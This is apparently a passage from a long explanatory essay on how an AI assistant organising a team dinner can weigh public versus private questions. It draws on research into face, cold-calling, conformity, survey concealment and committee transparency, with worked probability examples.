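| One person, but the assistant has no idea who | 20% | 33% |
| All four have the same information | 80% | 80% |
| Each person has a different part, and the assistant needs all of them | 41%, if it names all four | 1% |

When the assistant knows that only Ben has the answer, asking the whole group gives him a reason not to reply. When it has no idea which of the four knows, naming one person usually means asking someone who can't help. On these figures, naming Ben is better if there is more than about a 42% chance that he is the one who knows. His message about sorting out the bistro had raised the assistant's estimate to 50%, which is enough to name him.

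It can also combine the two forms: "Ben, do you know if the bistro sends invoices? If not, does anyone else?" Ben still has to respond, but the others know they can help if he can't. This also makes it easier for him to admit he doesn't know.

The group figures may be too low when only one person has the answer. People are more willing to take responsibility when they feel that only they can help, so Ben might well reply to a group question if he realises that nobody else dealt with the bill. Asking for "whoever booked the last dinner" makes this clearer to him than asking "does anyone know?"

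When all four people know the answer, asking the group works as well as naming one person, even though each is less than half as likely to reply as a named person would be. With eight people who know the answer, the group question's chance of success rises to 96%. A group question therefore works well for something like the office's street address, which everyone can supply and the assistant can accept from any of them.

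Asking the whole group works badly when each person has to supply something, such as what they can't eat. Once Ben has written "no allergies", the question can look answered, and silence from the others could mean they have no allergies or haven't read it. The assistant should name all four people, or ask each of them in private if the answers might be sensitive. Even when all four are named, there is only a 41% chance that they will all reply the first time, so the assistant also has to track whose answers are missing.

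## The cost to a person of being put on the spot

Naming someone in a question is effective because it puts pressure on them to reply, but that pressure also burdens them. If the assistant writes "Ben, does the bistro send invoices?" and Ben has forgotten, he has to admit in front of his manager that he doesn't know something he probably should. If it writes "Dev, are stairs all right for you?", Dev knows the answer, but giving it may mean telling three colleagues about his health.

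Dev could refuse to answer, but a refusal is also informative. Suppose 2% of people who can climb stairs would refuse to answer such a question, compared with half of those who can't. If Ana thought there was a 30% chance that Dev can't climb stairs, hearing "I'd rather not say" should raise her estimate to 91%.

A public question can also make someone commit too early. If the assistant asks Ana in the chat whether the company will pay for wine, she may say yes before she has looked at the budget. She then has to pay for it anyway or go back on her word in front of her team.

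### Face

Goffman wrote about *face*, the good opinion that people claim for themselves in front of others. *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) made face the basis of a general theory of polite speech, drawing mainly on English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language. *Face-threatening Acts* (Wang, 2009) summarises the theory's *positive face* as the want to be liked and its *negative face* as the want to maintain one's personal territory. Negative face also includes the want to act without interference. A *face-threatening act* goes against either of these wants.

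The question about invoices threatens Ben's positive face if he doesn't know the answer. The question about stairs intrudes on Dev's territory even if his colleagues wouldn't think less of him. The question about wine limits Ana's freedom now and threatens her positive face later if she has to change her mind.

Brown and Levinson's formula for the seriousness of a threat is

W = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R

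W is the *weightiness* of the act. D is the social distance between the speaker S and the hearer H, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much that kind of act imposes. The formula fits how people take more care over a request to a stranger or a boss, but it has no separate term for an audience. When the assistant questions Dev, D and P are the same whether or not Ana is reading, so R would have to account for her presence. Ana's power over Dev probably matters much more here than any power Dev has over the assistant.

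O'Driscoll (2007), in *What's in an FTA?*, argues that the formula doesn't work and that no act is face-threatening in itself. In his view, an act's severity depends on how much it would change someone's face and how much face matters to the people involved at that moment. Their reactions ultimately determine both.

One of Wang's examples is also about choosing a restaurant. A woman and her friend plan to eat hot pot, a meal that diners cook in boiling broth, and the woman offers to change the plan. In Brown and Levinson's theory, an offer threatens the hearer's face because accepting it puts her in the speaker's debt. But Wang sees this offer as considerate, because the friend had terrible diarrhoea after her last hot pot. The friend says "it's okay" and they keep the plan. Someone who didn't want to cause trouble would say the same, so her reply is weak evidence that the offer was harmless.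 Still, an assistant that brought up her digestion in front of her manager would probably embarrass her much more, even if it used the same words.

### Calling on students who haven't volunteered

Many teachers deliberately question students by name in public. In *cold-calling*, an instructor picks a student who hasn't volunteered and asks for an answer in front of the class.

*Impact of Cold-Calling on Student Voluntary Participation* (Dallimore, Hertenstein and Platt, 2012) found that more students volunteered answers in classes with a lot of cold-calling than in classes with little, and that this number rose over time. Students in the first group of classes also became more comfortable taking part, while comfort in the other classes didn't change. The study covered 16 sections of a college accounting course and well over 600 students, according to Learning and the Brain's *Cold Calling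 and Bad Pizza*. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Dallimore, Hertenstein and Platt, 2019) found that cold-calling was associated with more volunteering by both men and women. With cold-calling, women answered as many voluntary questions as men, and neither group felt uncomfortable.

*Cold Calling and Classroom Discussions*, a 2024 commentary from the Learning Scientists, points out that the 2019 study can't establish that cold-calling makes students participate, and calls for a true experiment. For example, instructors who cold-call a lot might also be better at running discussions.

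Cold-calling looks much worse in interviews. Cooper, Downing and Brownell (2018), in *The influence of active learning practices on student anxiety*, interviewed 52 students from large biology courses at an American university. They asked what made students more or less anxious in class, without suggesting any particular practice. Thirty-two brought up cold-calling, of whom 31 said it made them more anxious and one said it had no effect.

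The main reason was *fear of negative evaluation*, the dread of being judged badly by other people. One student, Celeste, said her brain stopped when an instructor called on her in a large group, though she could have answered in a small one. Serena knew the answer but couldn't turn it into a clear sentence. Emmy took part less after a bad experience, and Quinn said that many people stopped coming to lectures because of cold-calling. So if an assistant puts a well-informed person on the spot, that person may give a worse answer than they otherwise would and answer less often afterwards.

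The two sets of findings are less contradictory than they seem. Cooper and colleagues invited 1,086 students to interviews, and the 52 who came may not be typical. Class size may also matter. The accounting sections averaged about 40 students, whereas some biology students described speaking in much larger classes. One said that a smaller class would make him less anxious. Average comfort can also rise while a few students suffer badly, and if those students stop attending, an end-of-term survey will miss them.

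In two larger surveys, introductory biology students reported how anxious various practices made them. *Clickers* are handheld devices that let the whole class answer a multiple-choice question at once.

| Practice | Average anxiety in 2017 (scale of 1 to 5) | Average anxiety in 2020 (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The instructor calls on the student | 3.68 | 4.82 |
| The student volunteers an answer | 3.47 | 4.04 |
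| Group work | 2.92 | 2.65 |
| Clickers | 2.73 | 2.67 |

The first set of figures comes from *Student anxiety in introductory biology classrooms* (2017) and the second from *How do undergraduates cope with anxiety resulting from active learning practices* (2020). In both surveys, volunteering was nearly as stressful as cold-calling and much more stressful than clickers. The difference between clickers and volunteering was 78% of the difference between clickers and cold-calling in the first survey and 64% in the second. Speaking in front of everyone may therefore cause more of the anxiety than being chosen by the instructor. This fits the chat experiment by Do and colleagues, in which private messages were less embarrassing than public ones but naming someone made no significant difference.

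### From classrooms to colleagues

An assistant's questions should be easier to answer than a teacher's in some ways. Quinn disliked answering in front of "a professor who clearly knows the answer", but the assistant doesn't know whether the bistro sends invoices, so its question is less like a test. Ben can also search his email before he replies, without anyone watching, so his mind is less likely to go blank than Celeste's.

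However, Dev's answer about stairs stays in the chat, whereas a class soon moves on from a student's wrong answer about chemistry. Practice might make it easier to speak in class, but it won't help Dev much, because he can reveal his trouble with stairs to these colleagues only once. The classroom research is mostly about the fear of looking stupid, so it is better evidence about Ben's embarrassment over a forgotten invoice than about Dev's embarrassment over stairs.

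Knowing colleagues well may also help more with some questions than with others. One student Cooper and colleagues interviewed was happy to share ideas with a friend she had known for a year, because the friend would still think she was smart if she said something stupid. With someone she had just met, she felt that her first remark made a big impression. By this reasoning, Chloe risks more than Ben by giving a poor answer. But a long friendship with Ben wouldn't necessarily make Dev want to tell him about a health problem.

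The purpose of the question matters too. A teacher can justify some discomfort if the student learns from it, but the assistant is asking to book a table. Even in teaching, Edutopia concludes from the research that cold-calling causes more anxiety than learning when teachers use it mainly to catch inattentive students. An assistant would do something similar by naming Dev just to check that he was reading the chat.

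### Putting a number on embarrassment

The assistant has to compare embarrassment with the quality of a dinner. In the earlier division of the group's utility, the bistro is worth 1 more to each person than the canteen if Dev can climb the stairs, so an embarrassment of 1 means that a person would give up the better dinner to avoid the question.

How much a question embarrasses Dev depends on whether he has something sensitive to disclose, which the assistant doesn't know. With invented figures, the expected cost to him could look like this:

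| Public question to Dev | Cost if he has nothing sensitive to disclose | Cost if he has | Chance that he has | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite food, with Ana in the chat | 0.05 | 4 | 2% | 0.13 |
| Stairs, with only Ben and Chloe in the chat | 0.1 | 2 | 30% | 0.67 |
| Stairs, with Ana in the chat | 0.2 | 4 | 30% | 1.34 |

Even the question about food could be painful for someone with an eating disorder, but this is so unlikely that the expected harm is low. The expected harm of the question about stairs is ten times as high in front of the same people. A truthful answer to it is worth 2.8 to the group, so it would still be worth asking if Dev always told the truth. But if he conceals his need 40% of the time in the shared chat, as in the earlier example, his answer is worth only 0.88. The question then does more harm than good, assuming it hurts him as much when he conceals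 his need as when he reveals it.

An assistant shouldn't decide whether to ask someone a question based only on the most likely cost to them. Dev can probably climb stairs, in which case asking him in front of Ana costs him only 0.2. An assistant that used this figure would ask him, because it would ignore the 30% chance that the cost is 20 times as high.

A strong suspicion can be a reason not to ask. As the assistant becomes surer that Dev can't climb stairs, the expected embarrassment of asking him rises, and his answer becomes less likely to move the dinner to the bistro. On these figures, once the assistant puts the chance that he can't above about 49%, it should book the canteen without asking, even if he would answer truthfully.

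The assistant can't find out how hard a question would be on Dev by asking "Dev, would you mind a question about stairs?", because that also raises the subject. It could instead treat any question about health, money, religion or family as sensitive for everyone, which is safer than trying to guess who has a secret. It can then adjust for who is present, particularly anyone with power over the person being asked. If Dev has already mentioned his bad knee in this chat, a follow-up question is much easier on him.

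Averages are a poor guide to how one person will react. In the 2020 survey, students' ratings of being called on by name had a standard deviation of 2.05, far larger than the 0.78-point difference between the average ratings for being called on and for volunteering. An assistant will also find it hard to learn from its mistakes. If Dev reacts as Emmy did, he will write less rather than complain, and an assistant that waits for complaints will conclude that its question was harmless.

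### Ways to lower the cost

The assistant could give notice by writing on Monday, "I'll ask on Wednesday whether a place with stairs is all right." Dev would then have time to decide how much to say, or to contact the assistant himself. This would have helped Emmy, who particularly disliked unexpected questions. But if there is a 20% chance that someone else takes the bistro's table by Wednesday, waiting lowers the value of Dev's truthful answer from 2.8 to 2.24.

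The assistant can also explain why it is asking. Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Step 3*, which profiles a law class of 80, advises instructors to tell students beforehand that they cold-call to increase participation, not to catch students out. The assistant could similarly say, "I check access before every booking," if that is true.

An easy way to decline helps too. In EducationHQ's *Let's normalise class participation with cold calking*, a teacher describes allowing students an occasional bad day if they discreetly warn the teacher. In the chat, the assistant could write, "Dev, are stairs all right? If you'd rather skip this, I'll book the ground floor." Dev can then get a suitable table for dinner without explaining anything.

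Skipping the question gives little away only if people who can climb stairs sometimes skip it as well, and that makes the question less useful. Suppose Dev always skips it if he can't climb stairs:

| Chance that he skips it if he can climb stairs | What a skip implies about the chance that he can't | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.8 |
| 25% | 63% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 46% | 1.4 |

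The assistant could ask all four people the same question, so that nobody wonders why it picked Dev. If the effort of reading and answering counts as 0.1 for each of the other three, this adds 0.3 to the total. Asking everyone hides the assistant's suspicion but not Dev's answer, and a single "no" after three cheerful replies could be very noticeable. If the assistant asks before every booking, the question will at least seem routine.

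Offering options keeps more of a person's reasons private. "Would you prefer the bistro upstairs or the canteen, which is cheaper and on the ground floor?" gives Dev two possible reasons to pick the canteen, so neither his colleagues nor the assistant can be sure that he is avoiding the stairs. When the assistant has to choose between other restaurants next month, it won't know whether to look for a lift or a lower price, and will have to ask again.

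The assistant could also ask about the arrangement instead of the person: "Should the venue be step-free?" Anyone can say yes, including Ana if she just wants to be safe, and nobody has to say who needs it. But the assistant doesn't find out whether a single step would be a problem, or whether it can ignore stairs when one of the four is away. If Ana says yes only as a precaution and Dev could have managed the stairs, the group also misses the better dinner.

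The assistant could mention that the bistro is upstairs instead of asking a question. Linguists call such a hint *off record*, because the speaker leaves the hearers to work out its purpose. Dev doesn't have to respond, but if he doesn't, the assistant can't tell whether he is happy with the stairs or missed the hint.

The hint and the question about the venue also let someone else speak for Dev. If Ben immediately writes "Stairs are fine, we're all young", Dev has to either contradict him in front of Ana or accept a restaurant he can't get into.

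## How an audience changes the answers people give

An audience can change an answer in several ways, and only one of them can make the answer better informed. Ben's "we're all young" would make it harder for Dev to mention his trouble with stairs, but Dev might have kept quiet even if Ben had written nothing.

People learn from each other. If Chloe thinks the canteen closes at eight and Ana writes that it now stays open until ten, Chloe's next answer will be better informed. People also agree in order to be accepted. Chloe might prefer the canteen but write "bistro for me too" because Ana and Ben both chose the bistro. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) gave these effects their usual names. *Informational influence* leads someone to accept what another person says "as evidence about reality", while *normative influence*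 leads them to meet another person's expectations, whether or not they believe what they are saying.

The third effect is that people hide a fact or preference that would harm them if others knew it. Dev can do this even if he is the first to answer.

| Why the answer changes | Depends on what others have said | Depends on who is listening | Can improve the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Yes | No | Yes |
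| Agreeing to be accepted | Yes | Usually | No |
| Hiding something costly | No | Yes | No |

Even when people learn from each other's answers, their own answers can become less useful to the assistant. Suppose the only doubt about the bistro is whether it will invoice the company. There is a 70% chance that it will, and the values for each booking are the same as in the stairs example. Ben, who is right 80% of the time, writes that it does, so the assistant is now 90% sure. Ana remembers the bistro refusing, and her memory is right 75% of the time.

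If Ana hadn't seen Ben's message, she would have written "no". The assistant's confidence would have dropped to 76%, below the 80% it needs, and it would have booked the canteen. But she has seen it, so she also concludes that Ben is probably right and writes "yes, I think so". Her answer is an honest best guess, but it leaves out the refusal, so the assistant never learns about it. On average, Ana's answer adds 0.16 to the value of Ben's if she gives it independently, and nothing if she has read his first. The assistant would do better to ask what she remembers about the last bill than what she thinks.

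### Wrong answers about the length of a line

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch gave people the easy task of saying which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each participant answered aloud just after a group of people who seemed to be fellow participants, but were working for the experimenter, had given a wrong answer. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 participants went along with the group on 36.8% of the trials in which it was wrong. A later analysis of 44 close replications found an average of 25%.

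Franzen and Mader repeated the line-judging experiment at the University of Bern, with 202 valid participants. Five confederates sat in a row with each participant and gave the wrong answer on six of ten trials. On those six, participants gave the same wrong answer 33% of the time. When the confederates answered correctly, almost no participants made a mistake, so the errors weren't caused by difficulty judging the lines.

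Other participants received one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and their error rate was lower, at 25%. Earlier experiments with money had contradictory results. In a 1996 experiment that Franzen and Mader describe, rewards roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. That experiment had only 90 participants, but its result makes sense if people conform both to please the group and to find the right answer. A reward for accuracy gives people a reason to stop pleasing the group if they can see the right answer, and to copy others who might know it if they can't. If Chloe has never been to either restaurant, telling her how much the choice matters could make her rely even more on Ana's opinion.

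Preferences and opinions are closer to what the assistant usually asks about. Franzen and Mader also asked their participants five political questions, after all the confederates had said yes or all had said no. When the confederates favoured more power for trade unions, 72% of participants did too, compared with 29% when the confederates opposed it. The difference averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions. The questions were fairly general, and people may hold firmer views about their own dinner. But if Chloe doesn't much mind where she eats, her "yes" after three others could reflect their answers more than her own preference.

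All these participants answered aloud, so the experiment can't show how many had really changed their minds. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) comes closer to separating the effect of information from that of social pressure. According to Franzen and Mader's summary, 38% of people changed their opinion on a local political issue after a group discussion, but only 8% did after reading information that contradicted it. This suggests that the presence of other people affects opinions, as information does, though the study had only 58 participants, and people may have heard better arguments in the discussion than they read.

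### Separating learning from agreement

Deutsch and Gerard varied who could see an answer. They gave 101 students at New York University the line task in two rounds, one with the lines in view and one from memory. Some students sat face to face with three confederates. Others sat behind partitions and pressed a button to answer, believing that the lights on their panel showed the other students' choices. The others' answers were wrong 24 times across the two rounds. Some students also wrote down their own answer before they learned what the others had chosen.

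| How the student answered | Average number of wrong answers copied, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Behind a partition | 5.92 |
| Behind a partition, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Behind a partition, after writing on a pad and before erasing it | 3.90 |
| Behind a partition, after writing on unsigned paper | 1.37 |
| Face to face, after writing on unsigned paper | 1.67 |
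| Face to face, after writing on signed paper for the experimenter | 2.52 |

The partition removed only about a sixth of the copied errors. Deutsch and Gerard conclude that the students also treated the others' answers as information, since even those behind partitions made more errors than people who judge lines alone. The partition may not have fully tested anonymity, because many students didn't realise that the others couldn't tell which answers were theirs.

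The prize had a much larger effect. Each member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of theatre tickets, which gave everyone a reason to be right. Yet the students offered this prize copied twice as many errors as those without one. Seven of the 15 said afterwards, unprompted, that they had felt an obligation to the other members, while nobody in the comparable condition without a prize mentioned one. The conditions had only 11 to 15 students each, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. But members of a team also share a goal, and the result suggests that a sense of belonging can influence someone's answer even when nobody is watching.

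Colleagues also have more in common than strangers in a laboratory do. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes a Bosnian replication of Asch's experiment in which participants conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

Writing an answer down first greatly reduced the copying when students used paper, and cut it by about a third when they used the erasable pad. Learning alone doesn't easily explain this, because a student who took the others' answers as good evidence could still have changed their mind after writing. Students probably wanted to stay consistent with what they had written. The same tendency would make Ben slower to accept a correction if he had written down the wrong price.

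Students copied slightly more errors when they had to remember the lines than when they could see them (2.60 against 2.20). Those who started with the memory round also copied more errors over the whole experiment than the other students did (5.71 against 4.12). Giving in once when they were unsure seems to have made it easier to give in again. So if an assistant asks Chloe in front of the group about wines she has never heard of, she might answer less independently when it later asks what she likes to eat.

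*Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out that when an experiment compares one group answering publicly with another answering privately, differences between the groups can obscure the result. Observing the same people in both situations would be more sensitive.

### Hiding something that others haven't mentioned

Participants in the line experiments had nothing to hide, but survey researchers have studied concealment more directly by asking about subjects such as drug use, abortion and sex. *Sensitive questions in surveys* reviews this work and finds that misreporting is quite common and depends largely on the situation. People edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble with third parties. How much they misreport depends on the survey's design and on whether they have anything embarrassing to report.

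Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) cite an analysis in which 30 to 70% of people whose drug use had been clinically confirmed underreported it. This is close to a concealment rate, since it counts only people who had something to disclose. In the dinner example, Dev's answer became worthless at a concealment rate of about 58%, which is within that range. Dev might be less likely to conceal than the drug users, because a bad knee is much less shameful than illegal drug use and telling the truth gets him a restaurant he can enter. But he might also be more likely to, because his audience, unlike a survey interviewer he has never met, may be able to affect his career.

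The error in a survey's overall total can make concealment look less common than it is, because the total includes people with nothing to hide. Blair and colleagues also report that early American election surveys overstated turnout by 10 to 15 percentage points. If 60% of those interviewed had voted, a 10-point error would mean that a quarter of the non-voters claimed to have voted, and a 15-point error that more than a third did. An assistant that looks only at how many people in a company give wrong answers will underestimate how often those with a problem hide it.

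In a *focus group*, several people discuss a subject with a researcher, so each person answers in front of the others. Researchers randomly assigned 65 female students to talk about body image either in a focus group or in an individual interview, and those interviewed individually disclosed more personal thoughts and feelings. But comparisons of the two methods have had mixed results overall. Hearing someone else admit to a problem may make it easier to mention one's own. If Ben writes that his back is bad and he'd like to avoid stairs, Dev can add "same here".

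### Committees that know the public is watching

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the US Federal Reserve. Its members discuss the chair's proposal, and then some of them vote. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared the discussions with the votes from 1989 to 1997, when Alan Greenspan was chair. In her corrected figures, 11.8% of voters voiced disagreement with his interest rate proposal during the discussion, compared with 19.3% of participants who had no vote. Only 7.5% of the official votes were dissents.

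Some members therefore argued for one policy and voted for another. Meade suggests they may have thought the disagreement too small for a formal dissent, or wanted to support the chair, who had to defend the decision in Congress. They may have spoken up anyway to influence later meetings. She also cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, in which judges dissented in 40% of private conference votes but only 9% of official decisions. If Ben complains that the bistro is noisy and then votes for it, the assistant should remember the complaint the next time it books a table.

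The Federal Reserve also provided a natural experiment. It had taped its meetings since the 1970s, but members believed that staff erased the tapes after preparing the minutes. In October 1993, Greenspan revealed that transcripts existed, and the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the past transcripts, and future ones after five years. He had warned that publicity would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

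Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found evidence that the change made members more reluctant to voice dissent. An earlier version (2004) reports this for opinions on both current interest rates and the likely direction of future policy.

But economic conditions also changed over those years, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compared less experienced members with more experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers have more reason to worry about their reputations. The study used software to identify the topics in each speech. After the change, newcomers cited more numbers and covered more topics when the committee discussed the economy, which members prepare for. In the less scripted discussion of what to do, they interrupted less, raised fewer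 topics and used less dissenting language.

Hansen and colleagues found both conformity and what economists call *discipline*, which means that people prepare better when they expect others to judge them. The newcomers gained influence over what their colleagues talked about, which suggests that the benefit of preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez-Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2025) also estimates that publishing the deliberations improves welfare compared with keeping them private.

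For the dinner, the care people take in front of an audience would help with anything they can look up. Ben might search his email for the invoice before answering in front of Ana, whereas he would have guessed in a quick direct message. Dev already knows whether he can climb stairs, so an audience gives him a reason to hide the answer and doesn't help him get it right.

### Pretending to know

Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested the effect of publicity in a laboratory, where they could control what each person knew. Two committee members had to decide whether a jar was blue or red. Each had a 25% chance of being well informed and seeing a ball that always matched the jar's colour. Otherwise, the ball matched only 55% of the time. The members announced their colours to each other, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The committee chose red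 only if both voted for it.

A third participant, the observer, then estimated how likely each member was to be well informed. The members were paid only according to that estimate, so a correct decision earned them nothing directly. In one version, the observer saw only the committee's decision. The second version added each member's vote, and the third added the whole conversation.

| | Only the decision visible | Votes visible | Votes and conversation visible |
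|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 27.0% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| Wrong when the jar was blue | 28.3% | 15.5% | 15.8% |
| Wrong when the jar was red | 25.8% | 46.1% | 50.7% |
| Members who said how well informed they were | 91.5% | 89.0% | 49.5% |
| False claims, among claims to be well informed | 0.7% | 7.8% | 51.4% |

The overall difference in wrong decisions could be due to chance, but the differences for each colour are too large to be. People were more likely to stick to the colour they had first seen when the observer could see everything, so they agreed less often on red, the choice that needed both votes. Poorly informed members who heard a partner claim to be well informed and to have seen the other colour always switched when the observer could see only the decision, but fewer than half switched when the observer could see everything. Switching would then have shown the observer that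 their first answer was a guess.

In front of Ana, Ben may likewise claim to be sure about the invoice when he isn't, and then defend the claim. The assistant should give less weight to how confident he sounds there, but it shouldn't ignore him. Even when everything was visible, 49% of the people who claimed to be well informed were telling the truth, about twice the 25% expected by chance. Silence was also informative, since 89% of the people who didn't say how well informed they were had seen an unreliable ball.

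Fehrler and Hughes expected people whose votes were visible, but whose conversation wasn't, to be as open with each other as when only the decision was visible. Most were, but the well-informed members lied about their colour 19% of the time, possibly to look better than their partners, who would otherwise have voted correctly too. A private conversation can therefore suffer if people know that their individual votes will become public.

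### When an audience makes answers more useful

Some questions are better asked in front of the group. If Ben writes in the chat that the bistro closes on Mondays, anyone who has eaten there on a Monday can correct him. If he said so in a direct message, the assistant would plan around his mistake before anyone else saw it. Participants in Franzen and Mader's line experiment gave the right answer two-thirds of the time even after everyone before them had given the same wrong one, and contradicting Ben alone is easier than contradicting a whole group.

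This works only if someone else knows the fact. Nobody can correct Chloe about what she likes, and if Ben corrected Dev's "it's fine", he would be disclosing Dev's health for him.

An audience also makes it harder for people to go back on what they said. If Ana tells the whole team that the company will pay for wine, the others can order it without worrying that she will deny it later. The assistant should therefore ask for permissions and promises in front of the group, provided the speaker has had time to check details such as the budget. It should be more careful about asking publicly for opinions that may need to change as people learn more, because someone who has taken a public position may keep defending it after the evidence no longer supports it.

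### Reading "it's fine"

The assistant can allow for the audience by using a different concealment rate for each situation. With a 30% chance beforehand that Dev can't climb stairs, and invented rates, his "it's fine" leads to quite different conclusions:

| Where Dev writes "it's fine" | Concealment rate | Chance that he can climb stairs |
|---|---|---|
| In a direct message | 10% | 96% |
| In a chat with only Ben and Chloe | 25% | 90% |
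| In the shared chat with Ana | 40% | 85% |
| In the shared chat, after Ana has written that she loves the bistro | 65% | 78% |

The assistant needs more than 80% to book the bistro, so in the last case it should book the canteen despite Dev's answer. The rate is higher in that case because Dev has two reasons to say "it's fine": he may not want Ana to know about his health, and he may not want to spoil her plan.

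The topic matters as much as the audience. If the assistant asks whether seven o'clock suits everyone, few people have an embarrassing reason to object, so the assistant can mostly trust an answer of "fine", even with Ana there.

An answer that goes against social pressure deserves more trust than one that goes along with it. If Dev writes in front of Ana that he can't manage stairs, the assistant should believe him, since he had little reason to make it up. Or suppose Chloe is equally likely to prefer the bistro or the canteen, and Ana has just praised the bistro. Chloe would agree with Ana 95% of the time if she preferred the bistro and 60% of the time if she preferred the canteen. If she replies "bistro for me too", the chance that she prefers the bistro rises only from 50% to 61%, whereas "I'd rather go to the canteen" would raise the chance that she prefers the canteen to 89%, so the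 assistant shouldn't count the two replies as equal votes.

### Why the concealment rate is hard to estimate

The assistant rarely finds out what people withhold. Suppose 15% of the people it asks about stairs say they need to avoid them. That could mean that 15% have trouble with stairs and all of them say so, or that 30% do and half conceal it, and the assistant can't tell which from the replies. Researchers studying drug use could check answers against clinical evidence, but an employer's assistant should not look at Dev's medical records.

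Later events don't show whether Dev's "it's fine" was true, either. If the assistant books the bistro and Dev cancels that afternoon, saying he is "snowed under", he may be hiding a bad knee or may just have too much work. If the assistant books the canteen to be safe, it doesn't learn whether he meant it.

Comparing public and private answers helps somewhat in estimating how many people conceal things in front of a group. An assistant serving a large company could ask some people in shared chats whether they have trouble with stairs, and ask others, chosen at random, in direct messages. If 12% report trouble in the chats and 18% in direct messages, then at least a third of those with trouble are concealing it in the chats. That share is higher if people also conceal trouble in direct messages. For example, if 10% of those with trouble conceal it in direct messages, then 40% conceal it in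 the chats. The assistant would need to ask about 550 people each way to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, so a team of four can't supply enough data.

Even a good average for the company might not fit Dev. Personality does little to predict who gives way to a group. Franzen and Mader measured intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and five broad personality traits, and found that only openness to experience was convincingly related to conformity, a result they say needs replicating before anyone relies on it. Rates also change with the situation. Dev may be frank until the week of his performance review, and Ana's presence may matter less once she has mentioned her own bad back.

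If the respondent is a participant's AI agent, the assistant's developer could sometimes measure its conformity. The developer could ask the agent the same question in fresh sessions, with and without Ana's message in the chat, and count how often the answer changes. To distinguish blind agreement from learning, the message could contain a false claim that the agent has enough information to reject, as in Asch's experiment. Concealment would be harder to measure this way. If Dev has told his agent not to discuss his health at work, its answer of "no special requirements" would show only that it was following his instructions.

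## Asking in private

A direct message lets Dev answer without an audience, but his colleagues still see what the assistant does next. Suppose the whole team expects to eat at the bistro because the food is better. The assistant asks Dev privately whether he can manage the bistro's stairs, and he says he can't because of his knee. When the assistant then writes "I've booked the canteen" in the shared chat, Ana, Ben and Chloe see a change of plan that nobody discussed and have to guess the reason.

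### What the booking gives away

Ben has seen Dev wait for the lift, so he thinks there is a 30% chance that Dev can't climb stairs. Suppose the bistro is also unavailable 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, such as a private party. If Ben knows that the assistant asked Dev about stairs, the news about the canteen should raise his estimate to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 81%. If he thinks there is only a 25% chance that the assistant asked, his estimate should rise to 58%.

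The assistant can't eliminate this leak without making the question pointless, because Dev's answer is useful only if it can change the booking, and a booking that depends on his answer is evidence of what he said. *CalBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents schedule meetings by private message or group chat, cites research since 2006 on how negotiation can leak private information. For example, if Dev's agent turns down every Tuesday afternoon, his colleagues can guess that he has a regular appointment then.

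A private question can be worthwhile even if the answer might leak. Using the earlier figures, Dev conceals his need 10% of the time in a direct message, so his answer is worth 2.32. If his colleagues work out the truth half the time when he reveals it, and this hurts him as much as the public question would have (4), the expected harm is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.54. The private question is then worth 1.78 after subtracting the harm. When he was asked in front of Ana, his answer was worth 0.88 and the expected harm was 1.34. But if Dev expects his colleagues to work it out, he may conceal his need in private too. If he does so 40% of the time, the private question is worth only 0.52 after subtracting the harm.

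### Hiding whose answer it was

The assistant could send the same private question to all four people and announce only the booking, or it could also report a total, such as "one of you needs a step-free place". Suppose Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that Ana can't climb stairs, and the same for Chloe, and that everyone answers truthfully. His estimate for Dev then depends on what he knows:

| What Ben knows | His estimate that Dev can't climb stairs |
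|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| The team is going to the canteen, and there is a 25% chance that the assistant asked Dev | 58% |
| The team is going to the canteen, and the assistant asked all four people | 61% |
| Exactly one of the four needs a step-free place | 66% |
| The team is going to the canteen, and the assistant asked only Dev | 81% |

Asking everyone doesn't hide Dev very well, because Ben already suspected him and can rule himself out. It also tells the whole team that stairs are an issue. On these figures, asking everyone reveals slightly more than asking Dev a question that the others probably don't know about.

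It works better if nobody seems more likely than the others to need a step-free place. If Ben thought each colleague had a 10% chance of needing to avoid stairs, the news about the canteen would raise his estimate for Dev to 29% in a team of four, but only to 11% in a team of twenty. However, there is an 88% chance that someone in a team of twenty needs to avoid stairs, so the assistant might as well book a step-free place without asking.

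Comparing totals over time can also reveal who gave an answer. If the assistant reports that one person needs step-free access in March and nobody does in April, when only Dev is away, anyone can work out that it was Dev. Totals are more suitable for mild preferences, such as "three for the bistro, one for the canteen", where a correct guess does little harm.

Getting consent gives Dev more control. The assistant could ask him, "Shall I tell the others you need the ground floor, mention only that the canteen is step-free, or give no reason?" He may be happy for his colleagues to know if he can choose the words. But the booking can reveal his need even if the assistant gives no reason, so the assistant should tell him what it will do before he answers. It could write, "If you'd rather avoid the stairs, I'll book the canteen, though the others may wonder why."

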